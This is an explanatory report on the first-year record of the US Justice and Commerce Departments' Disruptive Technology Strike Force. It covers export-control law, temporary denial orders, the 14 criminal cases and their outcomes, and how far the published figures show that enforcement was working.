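# The Disruptive Technology Strike Force's First-Year Tally and AI Priority, February 2024

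## What was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, and what could it do?

In February 2024 the US Departments of Justice and Commerce reported on the first year of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, their joint effort to keep sensitive American technology from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Justice Department's fact sheet, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year to Prevent Sensitive Technology* (2024), lists 14 criminal cases, temporary denial orders against 29 entities and new teams in three districts. That month Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, the department's second-ranking official, said the Strike Force would put artificial intelligence (AI) at the top of its enforcement priorities.

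Monaco had announced the Strike Force a year earlier, on 16 February 2023, at Chatham House, a research institute in London. Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, led it with Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Strike Force also included the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations (part of the Department of Homeland Security), and 14 US Attorneys' Offices, each of which prosecutes federal crimes in one judicial district.

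The Department of Justice's launch release, *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, places those 14 offices in 12 metropolitan regions: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, San Jose, Phoenix, Portland (Oregon), and Washington. New York and Washington had two offices each. Every office had a local team, called a cell, made up of its own prosecutors and agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Analysts from the same three agencies supported the cells from Washington. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*, given when he presented the first cases in May 2023, Olsen described the analysts' job as finding gaps in enforcement and setting priorities.

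The departments announced that the Strike Force would share data and intelligence, train field offices regularly, and keep closer contact with companies and foreign police. They announced no new offence or legal authority, so the Strike Force could act against exporters only through powers its members already had.

US law has no category called "disruptive technology". At the launch, the departments named supercomputing, AI, advanced manufacturing equipment and materials, quantum computing and biosciences. The South China Morning Post reported Monaco's description as "innovations that are fuelling the next generation of military and national security capabilities", which could cover a great deal. The law firm Steptoe observed that nobody had clearly defined the term's scope. The closest statutory term is "emerging and foundational technologies", which Congress told the Commerce Department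 in 2018 to identify and control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had identified 46 of these by September 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. In fiscal 2023 it imposed controls on only four of them, all marine toxins. Even the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China did not formally rest on the 2018 provision.

A prosecutor cannot charge anyone with exporting a "disruptive technology." The charges had to have another legal basis, most often export control law. The cells used the phrase to guide what they looked for, and officials used it afterwards to decide which prosecutions belonged to the Strike Force.

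### From an export to a case

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may go to certain places or people. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS's detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. According to the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’*, an exporter has to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The same component may need a licence for one customer but not for another.

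Most US exports don't require a licence. BIS valued exports under its licences at $8.5 billion in fiscal year 2023, or 0.4% of all US exports. It processed 37,943 applications that year, approving 85%, refusing 2% and returning the rest without a decision. Prosecutors in Strike Force cases typically accuse defendants of never applying for a licence, or of lying about who the buyer was. As a rule, BIS had not refused these defendants a licence.

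A case may begin when a manufacturer reports an odd order or a company discloses its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty. BIS officers also visit foreign buyers to check that the goods are where they should be. They completed 1,509 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, and a quarter led to follow-up, such as a licence refusal or a referral to investigators.

The next question is whether the export needed a licence, and the answer can end a case early. Licensing officers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classify the item and apply the rules in force for that destination and buyer. BIS calls the resulting licensing determination the first step in many successful enforcement actions. In fiscal year 2023, its officers completed 1,476 determinations for BIS's own agents and 1,935 for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The outside agencies' greater demand is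 a fairly practical argument for putting all of them in one cell with BIS.

The cell then investigates, and the case can end in a criminal charge, an administrative penalty, or both. BIS can impose administrative penalties by itself, but it needs the Justice Department for criminal ones. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, whereas BIS can penalise a company without proving intent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, a criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum administrative penalty, as of January 2025, was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a violator's right to export.

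Administrative penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, which makes them serious for a large company. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, for exports to a restricted buyer. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* describes that penalty as the statutory maximum.

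The software company Cadence Design Systems settled with BIS for $95 million in July 2025 as part of parallel criminal and administrative resolutions. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) puts their combined value at $140 million. Bosch, the German engineering group, avoided prosecution in June 2026. It cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

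The Strike Force pursued mainly criminal cases. Its first case to end in only an administrative penalty appears in November 2024, 21 months after the launch, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Releases New Edition of “Don’t Let This Happen to You!”* (2024). A count of the Strike Force's criminal cases therefore covers most of what its cells took to a formal charge or penalty, but it gives little information about the administrative work BIS was doing elsewhere at the time.

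### Theft of trade secrets

Some Strike Force cases involve conduct other than export violations. Olsen announced the first five cases in May 2023. In two of them, prosecutors accused software engineers of taking source code from their American employers to benefit Chinese companies. The code was for self-driving cars in one case and automated manufacturing equipment in the other. Steptoe found that only two of the five cases included any charge under the Export Control Reform Act. Other charges included smuggling, wire fraud, money laundering, bank fraud, sanctions violations and theft of trade secrets.

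It is an export offence to send goods abroad without the required licence, even if the exporter bought them honestly. Trade secret theft is a crime against the owner of the information. Prosecutors must show that the information was secret and valuable and that the defendant took it. They do not need a determination from BIS, because the offence does not depend on whether the technology was under export control. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with twenty for an export offence.

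Export-control and trade-secret cases can overlap in substance. Chenguang Gong, a California engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, some containing blueprints for missile-detection technology. Export controls seem clearly to cover such material, but Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, the New York Law Journal reports.

### The temporary denial order

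Criminal cases are slow, and goods can leave the country before investigators finish their work. BIS can act faster by issuing a temporary denial order, which bars a named person or company from taking part in any transaction under the Export Administration Regulations and bars everyone else from taking part in such a transaction with them. Much of the order's effect comes from the second ban. An airline may ignore an order against it, but a parts dealer or repair shop that keeps serving the airline risks a penalty of its own.

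The procedure is in the eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the government's online edition of section 766.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

1. BIS's enforcement staff ask the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for an order. In 2023 that was Axelrod, so the person deciding the request was both the head of the office making it and a co-leader of the Strike Force.
2. They must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation".
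3. The Assistant Secretary may sign without telling the target beforehand and without a hearing. The published order must define the imminent violation and explain why there was no hearing.
4. The order takes effect at once and lasts for up to 180 days.
5. The target may appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, but only on the ground that the evidence does not support the finding. The judge sends a recommendation within ten working days to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the Under Secretary decides within five more. The order stays in force throughout.

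BIS can treat a violation as "imminent" if it is either close in time or sufficiently likely, so it does not need to know when the violation will happen. It can argue that more violations are likely because the suspected past one was serious, intentional, concealed or apt to be repeated, and not just a technical slip or carelessness. BIS can make this argument before any court has found that the suspected past violation took place.

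The target has a better chance to argue against a renewal than against the original order. BIS must file its request at least 20 days before the order expires, and the target can oppose it in writing and ask for a hearing, which usually means oral argument with little or no access to BIS's documents. The only issue is whether the order is still needed to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can renew an order any number of times. It renewed its order against EMTRASUR, a Venezuelan cargo airline, in January and July 2023 and requested another renewal that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2024). BIS issued a 180-day order against the Iranian carrier Mahan Airways in March 2008 and was still renewing it in 2024.

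By the summer of 2023, BIS was filing these renewal papers every six months against a growing number of Russian airlines. In August it changed the rule to allow renewals of up to a year (Federal Register, *Revisions of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals*, 2023). To get a longer renewal, BIS has to present specific facts, not just a forecast, showing "a pattern of repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations" since the order began. It gave Mahan and the Russian airline Aeroflot as examples, and argued that longer renewals would deter such parties and warn other companies against dealing with them.

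The orders plausibly serve as a warning, but they seem less likely to deter the airlines themselves, since a party qualifies for the one-year renewal by continuing to ignore the order. BIS can reasonably expect the orders to make parts, fuel and maintenance harder to get. Renewals also mean that the orders are often temporary in name only. Of the 35 orders that BIS signed in fiscal year 2023, five were new and 30 were renewals.

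### How it differs from the Entity List and from a conviction

The first-year fact sheet also credits the Strike Force with contributing to additions to the Entity List, which is different from a denial order. The list names foreign parties to whom exporters generally may not send controlled items without a licence. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with the Treasury where appropriate, votes on names put forward by BIS's enforcement staff and others. It can list a party that has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that poses a significant risk of becoming involved, without finding an actual or imminent violation. A listing has no expiry date, and at the end of September 2023 there were more than 2,656 entries.

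The list is milder than a temporary denial order in one respect, because suppliers can still apply for a licence. In its annual report for 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Trump administration, complained that the Biden administration had granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the list, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. A temporary denial order ordinarily offers no similar option, and it can name Americans as well as foreigners.

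A conviction requires a guilty plea or a verdict, and it is the only one of these outcomes that can put someone in prison. After a conviction for certain offences, including export violations, smuggling and espionage, the Commerce Department may also deny the person's export privileges for up to ten years.

An administrative order can cut defendants off from U.S. exports long before a court sentences them, as the first Arizona case shows. In May 2023 prosecutors charged Oleg Patsulya and a co-defendant with conspiring to send aircraft parts to Russian airlines. Alongside the charges, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a temporary denial order against both men and five entities, according to its *Export Enforcement* review of that year. Both defendants pleaded guilty. In April 2025, almost two years after the order, the court sentenced one to 70 months and the other to two years.

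## What did the first-year tally count?

The Justice Department's first-year fact sheet, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), covers 14 cases, including the Arizona aircraft-parts prosecution. Each case is one prosecution, regardless of how many defendants it has or whether they have been arrested. Seven cases concerned Russia, four China and three Iran. None concerned North Korea, the fourth country on the Strike Force's list.

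The tally of 14 leaves out some export prosecutions from the period. In its review of 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also listed charges against two Kansas men over avionics, and against a Russian who allegedly supplied electronic devices to Russia's security service and to North Korea. The fact sheet includes neither case and gives no criteria for counting a prosecution as the Strike Force's.

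The table gives the month of the charges or the arrest. For defendants at large, the latest information is often the original announcement, which may be some months older than February 2024.

| Date | Defendants | Technology | Destination | Alleged offences | Status, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Oleg Patsulya, Vasilii Besedin | Aircraft parts, including brakes | Russia | Export violations, money laundering | Both arrested |
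| May 2023 | Nikolaos Bogonikolos | Electronics and testing equipment, some for quantum cryptography | Russia | Wire fraud, smuggling | Arrested in France |
| Aug 2023 | Arthur Petrov | Microelectronics | Russia | Export violations, smuggling, wire fraud, money laundering | Arrested in Cyprus |
| Sept 2023 | Maxim Marchenko | Microelectronics | Russia | Smuggling | Charged, apparently arrested |
| Oct 2023 | Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, Nikolay Goltsev, Kristina Puzyreva | Electronics used in missiles and drones | Russia | Export and sanctions violations, money laundering | All arrested; Puzyreva pleaded guilty |
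| Nov 2023 | Nikolay Grigorev, Nikita Arkhipov, Artem Oloviannikov | Electronic components | Russia | Export violations | Grigorev arrested; two at large |
| Jan 2024 | Ilya Kahn | Semiconductors | Russia | Export violations | Arrested |
| May 2023 | Liming Li | Source code for precision measurement | China | Theft of trade secrets | Arrested |
| May 2023 | Weibao Wang | Source code for autonomous systems | China | Theft of trade secrets | At large in China |
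| Dec 2023 | Hans De Geetere | Accelerometers | China | Illegal export scheme | Arrested in Belgium |
| Feb 2024 | Chenguang Gong | Blueprints for missile-detection sensors | China (suspected) | Theft of trade secrets | Arrested |
| May 2023 | Xiangjiang Qiao | Graphite for missiles | Iran | Sanctions violations, money laundering, bank fraud | At large in China |
| Jan 2024 | Baoxia Liu, Yiu Wa Yung, Yongxin Li, Yanlai Zhong | Electronic components | Iran | Sanctions violations, smuggling, false export information | All at large |
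| Feb 2024 | Abolfazi Bazzazi, Mohammad Resa Bazzazi | Aerospace and firefighting equipment | Iran | Sanctions violations, smuggling | Both at large |

The breakdown by country understates China's part. Kahn allegedly sent semiconductors to Russia through businesses in China, and Liu and her co-defendants allegedly supplied Iran through front companies in China. At least nine of the 14 cases involve China or Hong Kong when routes and suppliers are counted as well as destinations. De Geetere's case could also be listed under two countries, since BIS described his alleged scheme as exporting to both China and Russia.

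### Components, sensors and source code

The largest group, six cases, involved electronic components. Five of these concerned Russia, and the sixth was the case against Liu and her co-defendants. Two cases involved aircraft parts or other aerospace equipment, two involved sensors and two involved source code. Of the remaining two, Qiao's case involved graphite, and Bogonikolos's involved a mixture of electronics, testing equipment and battlefield gear.

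Some of the goods were ordinary. Liu allegedly sought integrated circuits and digital compasses for Iran, but also resistors, toggle switches and dowel pins, according to *Emily Liu*, a profile on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Only a few cases fit the fields the departments had named at the launch. Bogonikolos's alleged orders included equipment for quantum cryptography, Li's files were software for advanced manufacturing, and the graphite could count as an advanced material. No case involved supercomputing or biosciences.

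None of the cases concerned AI chips or AI models, though Wang's came closest. Apple hired him in March 2016, and he worked with a team developing hardware and software for autonomous systems, a category that includes self-driving cars. According to the Justice Department's account of the indictment, he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 but waited more than four months to tell Apple he was leaving. Apple's logs showed that he had opened large amounts of confidential material in his last days there.

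Agents searched Wang's home in June 2018 and found large quantities of Apple's data. He told them he had no plans to travel, then flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors unsealed six counts in May 2023, each covering one category of trade secret. Self-driving software normally relies on AI, but when the department announced the charges, it described source code for autonomous systems and did not call it AI.

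The same announcement mentions AI as background on Bogonikolos. A subsidiary of his Aratos Group reached the final of a NATO competition in 2021 with a proposal to use AI and blockchain in satellites, but the charges against him were about smuggling other people's equipment to Russia.

### The Brooklyn electronics case

Nasriddinov lived in Brooklyn, and Goltsev and Puzyreva lived in Montreal. According to the Justice Department's account of the complaint, Goltsev took orders from Russian customers in the defence and technology sectors, then approached American manufacturers and distributors under names such as "Nick Stevens". He and Nasriddinov bought the parts through two companies registered in Brooklyn, SH Brothers and SN Electronics, and received them there. They shipped the parts to intermediaries in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which sent them on to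 Russia. Puzyreva ran bank accounts for the scheme. SH Brothers made hundreds of shipments, worth over $7 million.

Russia had trouble getting these parts elsewhere, although they were not new inventions. The Commerce Department ranked many of them "of the highest concern" because Russian precision-guided weapons depended on them, Russia did not make them, and few manufacturers anywhere did. Some had the same make, model and part number as components in captured Russian equipment, including Orlan-10 drones, Ka-52 helicopters and T-72B3 tanks. These matches show that the parts were of the same type, but not that any particular component had passed through Brooklyn.

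The defendants' messages are better evidence of what they knew. In November 2022 they discussed a package that US officials were holding at Kennedy Airport. Nasriddinov wondered whether Ukrainian complaints about being bombed with such parts had prompted an investigation. Goltsev wrote that in future they would have to "load from several companies, not to attract attention".

Agents arrested all three on 31 October 2023, Goltsev and Puzyreva at a Manhattan hotel during a visit to Nasriddinov. Within a week a grand jury had indicted them along with four people whom prosecutors described as Russian procurement agents. BIS (2023) then announced a temporary denial order against all seven people and three companies, cutting them off from US exports.

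Puzyreva pleaded guilty in February 2024 to conspiracy to launder money, which is not an export offence. Hers is the only guilty plea in the fact sheet. The fact sheet describes her as one of three defendants in the case, although the indictment named seven.

### The missile-detection files

Gong's case involved no shipments. He was an engineer and naturalised US citizen who joined a research company in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for its infrared sensors. According to BIS's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Arrest in Two Separate Illicit Technology Transfer* (2024), he began copying files to three personal storage devices around 30 March. He accepted a job with one of the company's main competitors on 5 April and copied hundreds more files before the research company dismissed him on 26 April.

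Some of the files were blueprints for sensors that help space-based systems detect nuclear missile launches and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Others were for sensors that let military aircraft spot incoming heat-seeking missiles and jam them. Prosecutors valued the trade secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars. Markings on the files included "EXPORT CONTROLLED", but the complaint charged only theft of trade secrets.

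The connection to China came from Gong's earlier career. Between about 2014 and 2022 he applied repeatedly to Chinese government "talent programs", which recruit experts living abroad. In 2014, while working for a technology company in Dallas, he sent a Chinese military and civilian research institute a plan to make converters like his employer's. He noted that exporting them from the United States required a licence. When the FBI searched his temporary home in May 2023, agents also found hundreds of confidential or proprietary documents belonging to that company.

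This history gave investigators good reason to worry about where the sensor files might go. But the last application for Chinese funding that prosecutors described was from around March 2022, before Gong joined the sensor company. When they announced his arrest on 6 February 2024, they did not allege that he had sent the company's files to China. In its review of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the alleged theft as "potentially for the benefit of the PRC". The fact sheet is worded less carefully and groups him with former employees "attempting to take such information to China".

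### Defendants, arrests and a wrong date

The fact sheet names 23 defendants: 12 in the Russia cases, four in the China cases and seven in the Iran cases. It describes 12 of the 23 as arrested. *Deputy Attorney General Monaco Delivers Virtual Remarks at Disruptive Technology Strike Force* gives the figure as "more than a dozen".

Marchenko's case probably explains the difference. The fact sheet describes him only as charged, but BIS's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), a copy of the same document, links his case to a Justice Department release about the arrest of a Russian money launderer. Counting him brings the number of arrests to 13, just enough to fit Monaco's phrase.

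Counting Marchenko, police had arrested ten of the 12 defendants in the Russia cases, three of the four in the China cases and none of the seven in the Iran cases. Monaco told the Strike Force that the people it had arrested would "now answer as criminal defendants in U.S. courts". Police had arrested at least three of them in France, Cyprus and Belgium, so bringing those three to a U.S. court depended on other countries.

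The fact sheet dates the charges against Liu and her three co-defendants to January 2023, a month before the Strike Force existed. The year is almost certainly a mistake for 2024. In the Justice Department's release, *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran*, Matthew Axelrod, the Strike Force's co-leader at BIS, refers to "Today's indictment" and ties it to the Strike Force. The release also mentions government advisories from June and October 2023. BIS's copy of the release is dated 31 January 2024, and Iran Watch dates the indictment to 30 January.

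The dating error may have affected a later total. BIS counted 15 new Strike Force cases in 2024 and 26 since the launch, which leaves 11 for 2023. The fact sheet has only 10 from 2023 once Liu's case is moved to the correct year. BIS may have kept the misdated case in its 2023 figure, even though it listed the charges among its 2024 actions. Or it may have added a case that the fact sheet left out.

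Charges can come years after the conduct. Prosecutors alleged that Liu's network ran from 2007 to 2020, and that the Bazzazis sought American equipment from 2008 to 2019. The FBI had searched Li's home in 2020. The Strike Force's agents therefore did not necessarily discover the schemes in its first-year cases that year.

### The 29 entities

The figure of 29 is the number of targets of temporary denial orders, not the number of orders. The fact sheet does not name the targets, but four orders from 2023 have 29 in total, so the departments probably counted those targets.

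| Order | Targets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, aircraft parts | Patsulya, Besedin, MIC P&I, Smartavia, Intermodal Maldives | 5 |
| June 2023, military and dual-use technology | Bogonikolos, the Aratos Group, Boris Livshits and four others from an earlier order | 7 |
| August 2023, microelectronics | Petrov, Zhanna Soldatenkova, Ruslan Almetov, Astrafteros Technokosmos, Ultra Trade Service, Juzhoi Electronic, Electrocom VPK | 7 |
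| November 2023, Brooklyn electronics | Goltsev, Nasriddinov, Puzyreva, Oleg Zenchenko, Yekaterina Vetoshkina, Pavel Chernikov, Vladimir Bochkarev, SH Brothers, SN Electronics, Suntronic | 10 |

Officials tied all four orders to the Strike Force. BIS did so when it announced the May order and again in August (BIS, 2023). For June, the link appears in a law firm's bulletin, Mayer Brown's *Sanctions Weekly Update* (2023). The match is not perfect, because the fact sheet refers to "airlines" and "freight forwarders" in the plural, while the four orders cover one of each, Smartavia and Intermodal Maldives. Without an official list, the identification depends mainly on the sum.

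The sum also depends on how many targets the May order covered. BIS's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2023) names five, including the defendants Patsulya and Besedin. In its review of 2023, BIS described the order as covering "five entities and two of the charged defendants", which suggests seven targets and would bring the total to 31.

If these are the right orders, at least 14 of the 29 "entities" were people, so that word is misleading and Monaco's "29 businesses" is wrong. Prosecutors had already charged eleven of them in the Strike Force's Russia cases, so the same person could appear in the tally both as a defendant and as an entity.

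Five of the targets had also been under a denial order since before the Strike Force began. In June 2023 the Commerce Department (2023) renewed that order, dated 13 December 2022, and added Bogonikolos and the Aratos Group to it. That leaves 24 new targets in the Strike Force's first year, all in orders that accompanied four of the seven Russia cases and none of the China or Iran cases.

The fact sheet gives no number for the Strike Force's contribution to the Entity List or the Treasury's sanctions list, only "numerous parties". Other records identify De Geetere as one of them. When prosecutors charged him, BIS put him and his companies on the Entity List and the Treasury sanctioned them.

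### Three new districts and a fifth agency

The Strike Force marked its anniversary with a summit in Phoenix on 7 and 8 February 2024. More than 200 people attended. The first day was for law enforcement only and included case studies, technical briefings and reports from the local cells. Companies and universities joined on the second day. A Ukrainian delegation described Russia's use of advanced technology in the war, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*.

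At the summit Axelrod and Matthew Olsen, his counterpart at the Justice Department, announced new teams in three more metropolitan areas. The teams were in the Southern District of Georgia, the Western District of Texas and the Eastern District of North Carolina, which include Savannah, Austin and Raleigh. The departments wanted teams closer to important technology industries. To help protect defence technology, they also made the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a Defense Department agency, a formal partner and the fifth agency in the Strike Force.

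Official descriptions of the Strike Force's size vary, mostly because they count different things. It launched in 12 metropolitan areas with 14 US Attorneys' Offices, each with its own cell. Olsen cited 14 local cells in May 2023, and BIS cited 14 locations at the end of that year. The three additions brought the number of locations to 17, the figure in BIS's review of 2024.

The Justice Department said that "all 15 of the local cells" gave one-year reports in Phoenix, which is harder to explain. It may have been counting metropolitan areas instead of offices, since 12 areas plus three new ones make 15. But the department had only just announced the three new teams, so they could hardly have had a year's work to report. One of the three may already have been operating, which would make 15 cells before the other two joined.

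Six of the original 14 offices brought at least 11 of the 14 cases. The Eastern District of New York, which covers Brooklyn, brought four, and the Southern District of New York and the Central District of California brought two each. Northern California, Arizona and the District of Columbia brought one each.

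## Did the numbers show that enforcement was working?

The fact sheet gave no earlier figure to compare with its 14 cases, so readers could not tell whether 14 was a lot. By December 2024, the Strike Force had charged 25 cases. That month Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, called that "a 50 percent increase in such actions" over the previous two years (Axelrod, 2024, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*).

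If 25 is a 50 percent increase, the earlier figure was about 17. The Strike Force did not exist in the earlier period, so someone must have gone through old prosecutions and picked those that resembled its cases. Axelrod did not name those prosecutions or explain how they were chosen, so an outsider cannot reconstruct the earlier figure.

The periods are also uncertain, because in the same speech Axelrod dated the launch to February 2022, a year too early, probably by mistake. Counting from the correct date, February 2023, the Strike Force brought 25 cases in just under 22 months, and the monthly rate rose by more than 60 percent. If the calculation started from February 2022, the 25 cases cover almost 34 months and the rate hardly changed.

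Even if the increase was real, new export controls on Russia would be another likely cause. The two years before the launch include a full year before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when most of those controls did not exist. BIS issued 15 rules against Russia, Belarus and Iran in fiscal year 2023 alone. Half of the Strike Force's first-year cases concerned Russia, and prosecutors would probably have brought more such cases after 2022 even without the Strike Force.

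### Enforcement outside the Strike Force

The annual reports of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are a better baseline because they cover all of its investigations. Those investigations led to 67 convictions in fiscal year 2023, which ended that September, the most since BIS began keeping track in 2010. BIS wrote in its report for that year that the Strike Force's efforts had "enabled" the record.

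None of the convictions in the report's table came from the Strike Force's 14 cases. Prosecutors charged seven of those cases during fiscal year 2023, none before May, and the first guilty plea came in February 2024. At least 25 of the table's entries concern guns, ammunition or gun parts, many of them bound for the Caribbean, Latin America or West Africa. The table also lists four people convicted over inheritance scams and a fishing company convicted in a wildlife trafficking case.

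Two years later the total was about the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, and this time the table includes six defendants from the Strike Force's first year. Their prison terms add up to about 161 months, out of 2,668 for everyone in the table. One man in a fraud case over helicopter parts received 405 months.

Convictions lag behind charges, so indictments may be a fairer comparison. BIS reported 112 indictments in 2024, when the Strike Force brought 15 cases. If one case is roughly equivalent to one indictment, the Strike Force accounted for about an eighth of those indictments.

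The Strike Force accounted for even less of the money. BIS imposed $303.4 million in administrative penalties in fiscal year 2023, and $300 million of that came from the disk-drive maker Seagate. Seagate had kept selling hard drives to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, and became Huawei's only supplier. In *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, Axelrod's deputy Kurland (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that the fine was the first penalty under a rule that extended US controls to certain foreign-made goods for Huawei. The fact sheet does not attribute the Seagate penalty to the Strike Force. All of BIS's other administrative cases that year brought in about $3.4 million.

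Most temporary denial orders also came from work outside the Strike Force. BIS issued or renewed 35 in fiscal year 2023, and only three accompanied Strike Force cases. Kurland said 26 of the 35 were against Russian and Belarusian airlines and nine were against other Russian or Chinese parties.

### Whose cases were they?

The Strike Force shared all seven of its Russia cases with Task Force KleptoCapture, which the Justice Department had set up in March 2022 to enforce sanctions and export restrictions on Russia. According to Kurland, KleptoCapture already gave priority to BIS investigations of Russian evasion when prosecutors decided what to charge. These cases therefore had a quick route to a prosecutor before the Strike Force existed. The Strike Force's cells may well have added agents and analysts, but we can't assume that the seven cases depended on them.

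The Kansas avionics case, which the tally leaves out, suggests how far a prosecution could get without being labeled a Strike Force case. Agents arrested the two defendants on 2 March 2023, two weeks after the Strike Force launched, and one pleaded guilty that December, two months before the first guilty plea in a Strike Force case.

Some of the investigations were also older than the Strike Force. The Justice Department announced the first five cases three months after the launch, which is very little time to build an export prosecution from scratch. Investigators had searched the homes of Weibao Wang and Liming Li years before the launch, and officials had stopped the Brooklyn defendants' package three months before the launch.

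The Justice Department later described Nikolaos Bogonikolos as a co-defendant of Vadim Yermolenko and Alexey Brayman, who were part of a network buying American test equipment for Russia. BIS added him to a denial order that predated the Strike Force.

The case of Chenguang Gong, the engineer who took the missile-detection files, is more likely to be the Strike Force's own work, because he took them after the Strike Force launched.

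Almost five years passed between the search of Wang's home and the public charges. A Strike Force cell may have finally moved the case along, or prosecutors may have been ready anyway and the Strike Force gave them an occasion to announce it. The published accounts don't settle which, and the difference matters a good deal in judging how strongly the count of 14 supports the claim that enforcement was working.

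### What became of the 14 cases

At least ten of the 23 defendants named in the fact sheet have pleaded guilty or been sentenced. They were charged in seven of the 14 cases. Five of those were among the seven Russia cases and two were among the four China cases, while none were among the three Iran cases. Axelrod is the source for Maxim Marchenko's sentence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's table for fiscal year 2025 covers the other six cases.

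| Defendant | Date of sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim Marchenko | July 2024 | 3 years in prison |
| Vasilii Besedin | December 2024 | 24 months in prison |
| Nikolay Goltsev | February 2025 | 40 months in prison |
| Nikolay Grigorev | February 2025 | 4 years of probation, $150,000 fine |
| Oleg Patsulya | April 2025 | 70 months in prison, $4.6 million forfeiture |
| Liming Li | May 2025 | 12 months and a day in prison, $14,000 fine, $17,674 restitution |
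| Nikolaos Bogonikolos | July 2025 | Time served (15 months), $451,000 restitution |

Goltsev's two co-defendants in the Brooklyn case, Kristina Puzyreva and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, also pleaded guilty in 2024, and Gong did so later.

The sentences were well below the 20-year maximum for an export offence, and they were not consistently longer for more advanced technology. Patsulya, who sold aircraft parts such as brakes, received the longest. Grigorev, whose customers allegedly included a supplier of Russian military drones, avoided prison.

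Cyprus extradited Arthur Petrov to the United States in 2024, but in April 2025 the United States released him in a prisoner exchange for Ksenia Karelina, a Russian-American whom Russia had jailed.

Two other cases had progressed less by the end of 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's review of that year still listed Ilya Kahn's case as an arrest, and Axelrod said only that the Belgian defendant, Hans De Geetere, had been charged.

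The remaining four cases are against Wang and the seven defendants in the Iran cases. All eight were outside American reach when prosecutors announced the charges, and none appears to have come before a US court since. Such charges can make travel risky for the defendants and warn suppliers away from a buyer. Each of these cases counts the same in the tally as Patsulya's, which led to a 70-month sentence.

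### From 14 to 26

The total had reached 24 cases and 34 defendants by 16 September 2024, according to a Justice Department release that Texas Border Business reprinted as *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The ten additional cases added only 11 defendants.

*Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* (2024), an article by the law firm Perkins Coie, summarises the five newest cases. In one, prosecutors accused a Russian living in the United States of sending drone electronics to Russia through Hong Kong. In each of two others, they accused a US-Iranian dual national of obtaining aircraft parts for Iran. The fourth case concerned laser welding machines for a Russian plant involved in nuclear weapons. In the fifth, an engineer at a Chinese state aerospace company allegedly posed as American researchers by email to obtain software from NASA and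 universities.

The first-year pattern continued in other ways. The Strike Force shared both new Russia cases in that release with KleptoCapture, and the alleged laser welding scheme ran from about 2015 to at least 2021.

In December, Axelrod gave the total as 25. BIS's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025), published on 2 January, gave it as 26.

The Strike Force brought cases at almost the same pace after its first year, even though it had added three local teams and a fifth agency. It brought 14 cases in its first 12 months and 12 in the next ten and a half months. This is weak evidence against the new teams, which need time to produce cases.

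The figure for denial orders seems not to have changed. It was 29 entities in February 2024 and "nearly 30" in Axelrod's December speech, which repeated the fact sheet's examples of airlines, freight forwarders and defence companies. He may have reused the old number, but if he didn't, the Strike Force hardly used its fastest tool in those ten months.

The last total the departments appear to have published is the 26 cases of January 2025. President Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded KleptoCapture in February 2025. It is less clear what happened to the Strike Force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's account of its fiscal 2025 enforcement doesn't mention the Strike Force, although the table of convictions includes Strike Force defendants. Neither department appears to have announced its closure, and agencies often stop using a predecessor's label while the same agents continue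 the same cases.

### How much was getting through?

A rising number of cases can mean that the authorities are catching a larger share of smugglers or that smuggling has increased. Telling which would require an estimate of how much controlled technology still reached the four countries, which the departments did not publish with their tally.

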